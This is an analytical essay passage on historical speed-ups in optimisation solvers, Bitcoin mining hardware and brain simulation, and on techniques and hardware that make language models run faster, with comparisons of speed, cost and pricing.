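*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes what seems to be the test behind these numbers. In late 2002, Bixby ran the 1988 version of the program CPLEX on a model with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables, using a computer of the day. It finished after 29.8 days. On the same kind of computer, the 1997 version took an hour and a half and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, which makes the 2003 version about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 one. The figure of 82 years, which nobody measured directly, appears to be the 29.8 days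 multiplied by the thousandfold difference in speed between the machines.

The famous model was also unusually favourable to algorithms. Across a set of test models, Bixby found that algorithms became 3,300 times faster on average between 1988 and 2004, and machines 1,600 times faster. Together they made linear programming about 5.3 million times faster. The algorithmic gain on the famous model was therefore about 13 times the average. The gain from machines was about half the gain from algorithms on average, compared with about a fortieth on the famous model.

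In the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the simplex algorithm, many people thought linear programming software had progressed about as far as it could. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a different approach, which led to a family of *barrier methods*. Competition from these methods seems to have revived progress on the simplex algorithm, and programmers found much better ways to run it on large models in which most of the numbers are zero.

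The improvement then slowed. Bixby saw little progress in linear programming algorithms between 2004 and 2017. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran old and new software side by side and included a Pentium III computer from around 2001 in the comparison. They also tested *mixed-integer programming*, where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline buys.

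| Problem and period | Gain from machines | Gain from algorithms | Total gain | Time per thousandfold gain, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988 to 2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 5.3 million | 7 years |
| Linear, 2001 to 2020 | 20 | 9 | 180 | 27 years |
| Mixed-integer, 2001 to 2020 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 years |

In 1985, experts were far too pessimistic about how much faster linear programming would become. In 2004, a forecaster who extended the trend of the previous 16 years would have been far too optimistic.

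The averages for mixed-integer programming include only models that both the old and the new software could solve. Of 240 models in one standard collection, the old software failed to solve 149 within a day, even on a modern computer. The new software typically solved those in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues argue that solving models the old software couldn't is more important progress than solving the others faster.

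Their results also suggest that the stage when a problem is solvable but slow can be narrow. Only 14 of their test models took the old software between two hours and a day. It either solved most of the others fairly quickly or couldn't solve them in the time allowed, so waiting ten times as long would have added few successes. A model usually became solvable because someone improved the algorithm. Better algorithms and better machines then both made it faster to solve, until it was so easy that only better machines made a difference.

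One very large linear model did go through a clear slow stage. When researchers made it public in January 2008, no available program could solve it. In April 2009 Christian Bliek solved it in a run that lasted 139 days, with each step taking 56 hours. About ten years later a machine with 88 processor cores solved it in 16.5 hours, 200 times faster. Bliek's run had too little main memory and had to keep its data elsewhere, so part of its slowness, like ENIAC's, came from moving numbers around.

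### Chips designed for one job

A more drastic way to speed up a calculation is to build a chip that does only that calculation. Bitcoin mining is a good example because miners had an obvious reason to pay for such chips. Bitcoin is a digital currency, and many computers jointly record its payments. To add a block of payments to the record and earn new bitcoins, a computer has to find a number that, combined with the block, gives a low enough result when put through a fixed scrambling formula, or *hash*. Miners know no practical shortcut, so their machines try one number after another.

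Taylor (2017) traces the hardware used to mine bitcoin, starting with ordinary processors in January 2009. The price of a bitcoin rose from 8 cents in July 2010 to a dollar in April 2011, and miners moved to graphics chips during that period. They then tried field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, and finally chips that could only mine.

| Hardware | When mining on it began | Example | Hashes a second | Watts per billion hashes a second |
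|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | January 2009 | Six-core Intel processor | 33 million | No figure |
| Graphics chip | September 2010 | AMD 7970 | 675 million | About 300 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | Board with four chips | 860 million | 45 |
| Dedicated chip | January 2013 | One ASICMiner chip | 330 million | 7.6 |
| Dedicated chip, newest process | Mid-2015 | Antminer S9 (189 chips) | 13.5 trillion | 0.1 |

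Some reports give larger figures for these gains. IEEE Spectrum's *The Ridiculous Amount of Energy It Takes to Run Bitcoin* gives an estimate that the best mining chips are 100 million times as fast as a 2009 processor. By Taylor's figures, an Antminer S9 is about two million times as fast as the four to eight processor cores that could have run the whole Bitcoin network at the start.

The first dedicated chips arrived soon after there was money to be made. Three people founded ASICMiner in July 2012, raised about $160,000 by selling shares online, and showed their first chip at the end of December. A competitor, Butterfly Labs, took orders worth more than $250,000 on the first day and promised delivery in November 2012. Its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, and customers waited up to a year longer.

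ASICMiner's chip was 40 times as energy-efficient as a leading graphics chip, even though it used a much older manufacturing process (130 nanometres instead of 28). The gain therefore came from the chip's design, which left out everything that mining didn't need.

Further improvements came mostly from manufacturing rather than design. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff separate the two by estimating how much faster a chip should be simply because it has more and better transistors, then dividing its actual gain by that estimate. The result is design's contribution. Between late 2012 and 2016, the number of hashes per second from each square millimetre of mining chip rose 510-fold. Transistors account for a factor of 307 and design for only 1.7.

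Miners could not have got the 307-fold gain by waiting. If transistor counts double every two years, three and a half years of ordinary progress give a factor of between three and four. The miners gained so much because they started with an old manufacturing process and moved quickly to the newest one. Other industries had already paid for much of the development in between, and mining profits paid for the move. A slow AI system could have similar room to speed up if it first worked on poor hardware, but not if it already used the best chips available.

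Graphics chips, which also began as special-purpose hardware, show a similar pattern at a later stage. Fuchs and Wentzlaff examined how many frames a second these chips drew in popular games between 2011 and 2017. Frame rates rose by a factor of four to six, but the contribution from better design ranged from a slight loss to a 44% gain. SIGARCH, a computer architecture society, published an explanation of why such returns shrink. When a calculation is fixed and simple, as in Bitcoin, engineers have little left to improve after the first good design. Graphics chips gain mainly from having more processing units working in parallel, which depends on fitting more transistors on the chip.

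The Bitcoin figures are also weaker evidence about serial speed than they appear. Each hash consists of 64 rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before. The chips get most of their speed by working on huge numbers of guesses at once, which raises throughput but not serial speed.

Bitcoin's users don't get blocks any sooner when miners add computing capacity, because the system raises the difficulty of the puzzle they must solve to keep the average time per block at about ten minutes. By July 2017 the puzzle was 850 billion times as hard as at the start, and a block still took about ten minutes.

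### What would have happened anyway

If better chips alone had made these methods fast, people could expect a slow AI system to speed up even if nobody worked on it. Linear programming allows the cleanest test because Bixby ran old software on a new machine. Without better algorithms, the production-planning model would still have taken 29.8 days to solve in 2003. The 2003 software would have solved it in about 16 hours on a 1988 computer, if such a computer could have held a model that large.

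According to Bixby, the latest mixed-integer programming software running on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software running on the latest machine by a factor of about 300. Bixby was speaking for Gurobi, which sells such software, but Koch and colleagues also found a larger gain from algorithms than from machines over the period they studied.

It is harder to separate general progress in computing from the forecasters' own efforts in the case of the weather forecast. At one doubling every 18 months, general progress would have made the forecast about two and a half times faster between 1950 and 1952, but it became 288 times faster. The new Princeton machine was closely tied to the forecasting project. Von Neumann built the machine, and he had also set up the project and persuaded Charney to lead it. The group had used ENIAC because the Princeton machine was delayed. After 1952, anyone who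 kept the program could have gained most of the remaining speed-up without further work.

General progress would therefore have made all of these calculations faster, but much later. In linear programming, a thousandfold speed-up took about 15 years from faster machines alone, at the fastest rate in the record, and seven years from faster machines and better algorithms combined.

### Cases that stayed slow

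Some problems remained hard despite all this effort. Koch and colleagues list five models from a 2003 collection that nobody had solved by the time of their study. Some other old models still take too long unless somebody rewrites the problem or writes a special program for it. Bixby describes an airline-style scheduling model whose first step took 18 hours. After 92 days the program had found a usable schedule, but could only guarantee that the schedule was within 3.7% of the best possible.

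Detailed brain simulation started much further from real time. In the postscript of October 2005, Bostrom described Blue Brain, a project that the Swiss university EPFL and IBM had begun that May. The researchers aimed to build an accurate software copy of a neocortical column within two to three years. A column is a small unit of the brain's outer layer, with about 10,000 neurons and 10 to 100 million connections. They intended to run the copy in real time on a computer that could do 22.8 trillion operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the day, Blue Gene/L, could do 260 trillion, so computing speed was not the obstacle for a single column.

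Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, nearly 900,000 times as many as the column. Dividing each estimate of the brain's requirements by the speed of Blue Gene/L gives the ratio of computing time to simulated time, if the machine had enough memory and wasted no operations.

| Level of detail | Operations a second for real time | Time on Blue Gene/L for one second of brain activity |
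|---|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate, from the retina | 10^14 | 0.4 seconds |
| Simplified individual neurons | 10^17 | 6 minutes |
| Blue Brain's detailed neurons | 2 × 10^19 | 21 hours |

The ratio varies from less than 1 to about 77,000, depending on how much detail a brain simulation needs to think. Nobody knew how much was needed, so better information about hardware could not have settled how slow a simulated mind would be. At Blue Brain's level of detail, running in real time required supercomputer speed to double about 16 times, which would take 16 to 24 years if the fastest machines kept doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months.

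Bostrom expected that success would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power that human intelligence requires. In hindsight, looking mainly to brain simulation for that evidence was a mistake. The AI systems that now do skilled work are language models, which do not copy a brain neuron by neuron. By Erdil's figures, a leading model of early 2024 that wrote 50 tokens a second used at most 5 × 10^13 operations a second, 400,000 times fewer than Blue Brain's approach would have needed for a whole brain. Those models were well below human level at many tasks, so the comparison does not establish the minimum computing power that human intelligence requires. But it does show that people can replace a slow method with a different one instead of speeding it up.

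### How far the comparison with AI holds

People write histories of linear programming and computer forecasting because both succeeded. A method that took a week to run in 1975 and was then abandoned probably has no written history. The successful cases can show that million-fold speed-ups are possible, but not how often slow methods become fast. To estimate that, someone would have to list the slow but working methods of some past year and find out what happened to each.

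Collections of test problems are the nearest thing to such a list, but Koch and colleagues warn that even these are biased. Collectors prefer difficult problems, while people in industry tend not to write down models that current software could never handle. The measured speed-up for the same software also depends on the time limit and how failures are counted. With a limit of one hour per model, and each failure counted as one hour, the new mixed-integer software was 37 times as fast as the old. With a 24-hour limit, it was 335 times as fast, and this rose to 8,125 times when each failure counted as 100 times that limit.

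Hardware gains have also slowed. Bixby's factor of 1,600 in 16 years means that speed doubled every 18 months. For a program using a single processor core, Koch and colleagues found a factor of 20 in about 20 years, or a doubling about every four and a half years. At the newer rate, a system with a slowdown factor of 1,000 would need 46 years instead of 15 to reach speed parity through better hardware alone. Extra cores don't always make up the difference. On the 13 mixed-integer models that took the new software longest, a single core was faster than eight in four cases, because the software spent most of its time on a first step that more cores could not shorten.

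AI chips have improved in other ways, so 46 years is not a forecast for AI. But a forecaster can't simply apply the rates of the 1990s.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the three-million-fold speed-up in the weather forecast was for one unchanging calculation, since Lynch followed the 1950 procedure exactly. AI developers rarely keep a method long enough for such a comparison. Gemini Deep Think, for instance, used a different method from AlphaProof.

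Linear programming is a closer parallel, because the problem stayed the same while the methods changed. Koch and colleagues observe that often no single algorithm had become faster, but the best choice in 2020 was faster than the best choice in 2001. However, all correct linear programming software finds the same optimal value, so only the time needs comparing, whereas the faster of two AI systems may write worse audits or proofs.

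A method that keeps changing leaves more room for improvement than Bitcoin's fixed formula does, but it makes dedicated chips a riskier investment. Fuchs and Wentzlaff note that frequent changes of algorithm can make specialised hardware obsolete. Sometimes the software has to adapt to the chips instead. In 2020 no leading program for linear or mixed-integer programming used graphics chips, which work well on full tables of numbers but poorly on tables that are nearly all zeros. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, a 2026 survey, lists the use of graphics chips among the field's newer techniques.

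These cases support the claim that a task will become fast more strongly than the claim that a particular system will. A forecaster predicting when AI will do olympiad problems or company audits at human speed should therefore consider more than how quickly the first successful system is improving.

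## How language models are made to run faster

A company can make a slow but capable language model answer sooner by cutting the time per token or by training the model to use fewer tokens. As with ENIAC's weather forecasts, much of the time per token is spent moving numbers, so most ways of speeding up a model move fewer numbers or move them less often.

### Why each token takes time

A language model stores what it has learned in its *weights* (also called parameters), numbers that it combines with the text at every layer. A chip has to fetch these weights from memory to produce a token, and a large model's weights take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The small stores beside the chip's arithmetic units usually hold only a tiny fraction of that, so the chip fetches everything again for the next token. This limits the speed that one user can get from one chip:

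tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

*Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes the chip can fetch from memory each second. Suppose a model uses 50 billion one-byte weights for each token, and the chip fetches 8 terabytes a second. The limit is then 8 trillion divided by 50 billion, or 160 tokens a second (6.25 milliseconds per token), however fast the chip can multiply.

Fetching a model's weights from memory takes far longer than doing the arithmetic with them. Erdil gives Nvidia's H100 chip a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes a second and a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. A weight stored in two bytes needs one multiplication and one addition, so fetching it takes about 300 times as long as using it. The chip can apply each weight it fetches to many users' requests. Under ideal conditions, about 300 people could share the chip before any of them had to wait longer,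 which is why sharing makes tokens so cheap. *RPU* (2026) notes that a chip serving only a few people at a time runs far below its arithmetic capacity.

The chip also has to read the KV cache, which holds results the model has stored for every earlier token in the conversation. Erdil estimates that Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. If the imaginary model with 50 billion weights stored as much, the chip would have to read 86 gigabytes to produce the next token, and the limit would fall from 160 tokens a second to 93. Long reasoning therefore takes longer both because the model writes more tokens and because it writes the later ones more slowly. Sharing the chip among users doesn't help with the cache, since each user has a separate one. Some newer designs store much less, such as DeepSeek-V3, which stores about 60 kilobytes per token.

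### Reading fewer bytes

Engineers can store each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16. By the formula, halving the bytes should double the speed. In Erdil's fuller model of a service running on several chips, halving the bytes cuts the time per token by only about 20%, because the chips also spend time exchanging results. The figures below are Erdil's estimates for Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, with each arrangement chosen to balance speed against cost.

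| Storage per weight | Tokens a second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 83 | $0.70 | 13 |
| 8 bits | 99 | $0.37 | 7 |
| 4 bits | 122 | $0.23 | 4 |

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 makes the service about 47% faster and cuts its cost by two-thirds, so lower precision helps more with reaching cost parity than speed parity. But rounding the weights can make the model's answers worse.

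A smaller model also runs faster because the chips have fewer bytes to read. Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a model with a quarter of the weights runs about twice as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. At their fastest, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

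Smaller models are usually less capable, but engineers can narrow the gap through *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives this as one reason a given level of ability becomes cheaper so quickly. It also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model that matches a large one's test score may therefore be worse at the work people want it for. Distillation probably can't turn a model below a certain size into a general agent.

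A *mixture of experts* is a large model that uses only part of itself for each token. Much of each layer consists of separate blocks, called experts, and the model picks a few of them at a time. If it picks one in eight, a chip serving a single user fetches only an eighth of the expert weights. Other users' tokens will often need other experts, though. With *b* users, and one expert in *s* active for each token, the chip fetches on average this share of the expert weights:

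1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*.

For *s* = 8, the share is 66% with 8 users and 99% with 32. The design therefore saves reading mainly when the chip has few users at once, but it saves arithmetic with any number of users. It doesn't save memory, because every expert has to stay loaded in case the next token needs it.

### Spreading one model over many chips

If several chips each hold part of the model, they can read their parts at the same time. They then have to combine their results several times in every layer before any of them can continue. In Erdil's simplest version of the calculation, a model with *L* layers on *N* chips takes

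time per token ≈ (reading time on one chip)/*N* + 8*L* × (√*N* − 1) microseconds.

If the imaginary model has 80 layers, the formula gives the following speeds.

| Chips | Reading | Exchanging results | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 ms | 0 | 160 |
| 4 | 1.56 ms | 0.64 ms | 454 |
| 8 | 0.78 ms | 1.17 ms | 512 |
| 16 | 0.39 ms | 1.92 ms | 433 |
| 64 | 0.10 ms | 4.48 ms | 218 |

Eight chips make the language model about three times as fast, but 64 chips make it slower than four do. These estimates are optimistic because Erdil's fuller model adds about 7 microseconds to start each exchange, which would roughly halve the speed on eight chips.

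Once a model is spread over many chips, better memory helps less than the bandwidth formula suggests. Erdil estimates that doubling the bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by 20% or less when the text is short. The company Groq built chips with up to 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth, 24 times that of an H100, but in 2024 services that used them were only two to three times as fast as the fastest ones on Nvidia hardware. (Each Groq chip also held so little, about 230 megabytes, that a large model needed a great many of them.)

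Erdil also compared three successive generations of Nvidia chips running Llama 3 70B. The model's top speed was 105 tokens a second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. The number of chips needed to reach top speed fell from 102 on the V100 to 24 on the H100, but each newer chip cost more to rent, so at Erdil's prices the total hourly cost rose slightly, from about $43 to $50. If every later generation also added only about 20% to top speed, a system with a slowdown factor of 72 would need more than 20 generations to reach speed parity through hardware alone. These small gains are evidence against expecting ordinary progress in chips to supply the doublings that the argument for speed relies on.

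### Drafting several tokens for the large model to check

A chip serving few users has spare arithmetic capacity. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) describes a way to use it, called *speculative decoding*.

1. A small, fast model drafts the next *k* tokens.
2. The large model checks all of them in a single pass, which takes little longer than producing one token because it fetches its weights only once.
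3. It goes through the draft in order. If it gives a token at least as high a probability as the small model did, it accepts the token. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, where *p* is the large model's probability and *q* the small model's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, using probabilities that correct for the small model's bias. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one token of its own.

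The correction ensures that every possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written alone, so the method costs nothing in quality. If each drafted token has the same chance *a* of acceptance, the average number of tokens per check is

1 + *a* + *a*² + ... + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*).

For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4 this comes to about 3.4. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models.

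The small model's drafts take time too. If each drafted token takes a fraction *c* of the time of a pass through the large model, the speed-up from drafting *k* tokens is the number of tokens produced per check divided by 1 + *kc*. With *c* at 0.1, drafting four tokens makes the system 2.4 times as fast. Drafting eight gains almost nothing more, and drafting sixteen brings the speed-up down to 1.9. Long drafts probably do even worse in practice, because the large model typically accepts later tokens less often, as *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) notes.

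Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, measured the effect on a single Nvidia A10G chip. Google's Gemma 4 E4B answered 360 requests, half of them with a companion model that drafted two tokens at a time. The requests were for short texts, numerical reasoning or tool use. With the companion model, speed rose from about 97 tokens a second to between 193 and 205, and individual prompts ran 1.91 to 2.19 times as fast. Each check produced 2.4 to 2.6 tokens, but the speedup was smaller than that because drafting tokens and sorting out which to keep made each round take roughly a fifth longer than an ordinary pass.

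For a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil's calculations also suggest a doubling, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at about a 12% higher cost per token. Drafting seems to give the most speed for the money among these techniques, but engineers can't repeat the gain indefinitely. At an acceptance rate of 80%, no draft of any length averages more than five tokens per check. The gain also shrinks when enough users share a chip to keep its arithmetic units busy, because checking the extra tokens then takes computing time from other users.

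### Reaching the answer in fewer tokens

Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting got a similar score with about 5 million. If both models generated tokens at the same speed, GPT-5.2 would finish almost nine times as fast. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

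This gain came from a new model, as did the gain from AlphaProof to its successor, and it arrived within eight months. By comparison, two generations of Nvidia chips raised Llama 3 70B's top speed by 45%. A forecaster who tracked only tokens per second would miss much of AI's speedup on a fixed task.

### Fast services and chips in 2026

AI companies now compete on speed as well as ability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model, at up to 750 tokens a second. It was offered to selected customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes the new speed as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

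The service runs on Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. Each chip has 44 gigabytes of fast on-chip memory, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). The model's weights stay in that memory, and the work passes from wafer to wafer as it moves through the model's layers. This removes most of the fetching of weights that slows other chips down, but it takes a lot of silicon. A model with a trillion weights of half a byte each would need a dozen wafers.

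The speedup was smaller for whole tasks than for single tokens. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and financial models, Cerebras found that the fast version completed tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard one. Under Amdahl's law, this would happen if the model wrote 14 times faster and about 12% of the original time went to something else, such as waiting for other programs.

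At 750 tokens a second instead of 50, the program from the beginning of the discussion would finish in just under five hours instead of three days. The expert needs one hour, so the slowdown factor would still be nearly 5.

OpenAI has also designed its own chip, called Jalapeño, for running language models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip's top speed for a single user with that of Nvidia systems. None of the systems used drafting.

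| Model | Jalapeño, tokens a second | Nvidia, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1,459 | 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 700 | 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 694 | 182 |

In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) give an outside view of the chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip's answers to a set of mathematics questions were as good as those from Nvidia chips. They thought the comparison somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño's real competitor is Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, which was already starting to reach customers. The tests also used short, single exchanges, whereas agents have long conversations that put more strain on memory. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the chips to be produced late in 2027.

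Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calculates that a rack of 128 Jalapeño chips has enough bandwidth to read a model with a trillion weights more than 2,000 times a second. Actual speeds are far lower, which suggests that communication between chips still takes up much of the time.

The Jalapeño chip is a small example of AI helping to speed up AI. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip went from initial design to *tape-out*, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, with help from its own models. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. Designing such a chip usually takes a year and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware, which also credits Broadcom, OpenAI's partner, with reusing parts of earlier designs. The project was fast by either count, but nobody has worked out how much of the speed came from AI and how much from Broadcom.

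The more specific claims are modest. OpenAI credits AI with shrinking two kinds of arithmetic circuit by 8% and 10%, which left room for more of them. AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. These gains are useful but fall far short of Yudkowsky's series, in which each doubling of speed halves the time to the next.

### What customers pay for speed

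The premise that success attracts money for speed looks well supported for leading models. The companies pay for new chips and also sell speed directly. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for $40 per million tokens written (*Fast mode for API Customers*), compared with the standard price of $20 (*Flagship models*). Anthropic now charges the same premium for the same maximum speed-up.

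At about 54 tokens a second, a model takes a little over five hours to write a million tokens. Fast mode could cut this to about two hours for an extra $20, or roughly $6.50 for each hour saved. That is worth paying if a skilled person is waiting for the result, but not if the model is working overnight.

Erdil used the services available in 2024 to estimate how much customers value speed. In the best fit, the value of a token rises with the cube of the speed, so a service twice as fast would be worth eight times the price. Tokens at 2.5 times the speed would then be worth nearly 16 times as much, far more than either company charges. The estimate is at most a rough guide, because it assumes that providers had already found the speeds their customers liked best.

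### The falling price of a fixed level of ability

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very quickly. In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found the same range in the prices of running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and attributes the fall to competition as well as better hardware and algorithms. At these rates, an AI audit that first costs 50 times an accountant's fee would match that fee in about 1.7 to 2.4 years.

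Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using data that ended in early 2025, found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of advanced science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Epoch AI has since called the analysis unsuitable evidence, because it does not account for how many tokens a reasoning model writes and is unusually easy for models tuned for the tests to distort.

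*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, an average of a little under threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Du tracks token prices within each class, and models in every class also became more capable, so the price of a fixed level of ability probably fell faster.

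These figures all describe cost, not speed. A company can make a model cheaper by fitting more users onto each chip, but each user may still wait as long as before. Capacity can also grow without anyone getting faster answers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure includes the effects of memory and the links between chips, so it suggests that chip makers are dealing with the real bottlenecks, but it still measures throughput rather than speed.

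### Where the gains go

Developers use part of every speed gain to run larger models. Tensordyne, a chip company, notes that DeepSeek-R1 had 671 billion weights in early 2025 and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion in July 2026. If the square-root rule applied, a model about four times as large would run at half the speed on the same hardware. The rule comes from models that use all their weights for every token, so a mixture of experts may slow down less as it grows.

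Prices have also moved in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $20 per million output tokens. Its mid-range successor, GPT-6 Sol, costs half as much, at $10. Customers who want the best available model pay $50 for the larger GPT-6 Astra, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Longer reasoning also slows models down. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, helps largely by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, each new ability is expensive every time it is used, and Ord expects this to last. Epoch AI agrees that new abilities are expensive at first but disagrees that they will stay so. In its example, the first AI to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model might cost $50,000 to use. If prices fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later.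 Epoch AI concedes that the decline could slow.

Epoch AI's case seems stronger for any particular task, while Ord's seems stronger for the newest achievements, where developers tend to use added speed to tackle harder problems, as the designers of chess programs did.

The strongest reason not to run models at full speed is that serving many people at once is cheaper. In OpenAI's tests of Jalapeño, the Nvidia system running DeepSeek R1 handled 11,781 tokens a second per kilowatt at its most efficient setting, counting tokens read as well as written. At its fastest setting, which gave each user 169 tokens a second, it handled only 118 per kilowatt. Throughput per kilowatt also fell about a hundredfold for the other two models. Most operators are now short of electricity, according to Shan and colleagues, so to give one customer the highest speed they have to turn away a great deal of other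 work.

Better chips can make this choice easier. At the same 169 tokens a second, the Jalapeño chip ran at 62% of its peak efficiency. With such a chip, operators could offer today's top speeds at close to ordinary prices, although they would face a similar choice at its limit of 700 tokens a second.

### How much faster models could become

The case that Gwern makes for much faster models starts from a programming task that a Llama model on Cerebras hardware finished in 1,500 milliseconds. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if engineers could bring that down to about 10, which is 150 times as fast, by combining several changes:

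- programming languages designed so that a model can express a whole program in a handful of tokens
- shorter reasoning, or reasoning inside the network that never becomes text
- several short attempts in parallel, with another model to pick the best
- smaller, heavily pruned models with fewer layers
- chips with one model's weights built permanently into their circuits, running at very high clock rates in a bath of coolant

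None of this breaks a law of physics, and a virtual-reality headset already redraws its world every 10 milliseconds. Gwern admits that hardly anyone would need a complicated program that quickly. Speed matters more in contests, where it can make up for a lack of intelligence. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape the other player is forming, and a trader who is slightly faster than the rest can take most of the profitable trades.

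The estimate assumes that the gains multiply, and they may not. Shorter reasoning, pruning and fewer layers all remove computation that the model may need for hard problems, and a chip with fixed weights becomes obsolete once a better model appears. The case is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks that stay the same for years, and less so for a system that has only just become able to do something difficult, since such a system probably has little ability to spare.

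In the 2024 exchange about AI's speed of thought, Erdil made the related point that serial speed tends to fall as developers make systems more general and give them harder tasks. At any one time this is clearly true of language models, since smaller ones run faster on the same chips. But the leading models have still become faster over time. In early 2024 Erdil estimated that a typical large model wrote about 50 tokens a second, and by August 2026 a far more capable one could write 750, at least for customers with access to special hardware.

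A participant who disagreed with Erdil predicted that if language models learned to do research on their own, they would do it 10 to 100 times faster than people, unless they needed extensive search to do it. Long reasoning has turned out to resemble that exception, because a model may try and abandon many approaches before it answers. It can therefore take longer than a person to solve a problem, even though it writes far faster.
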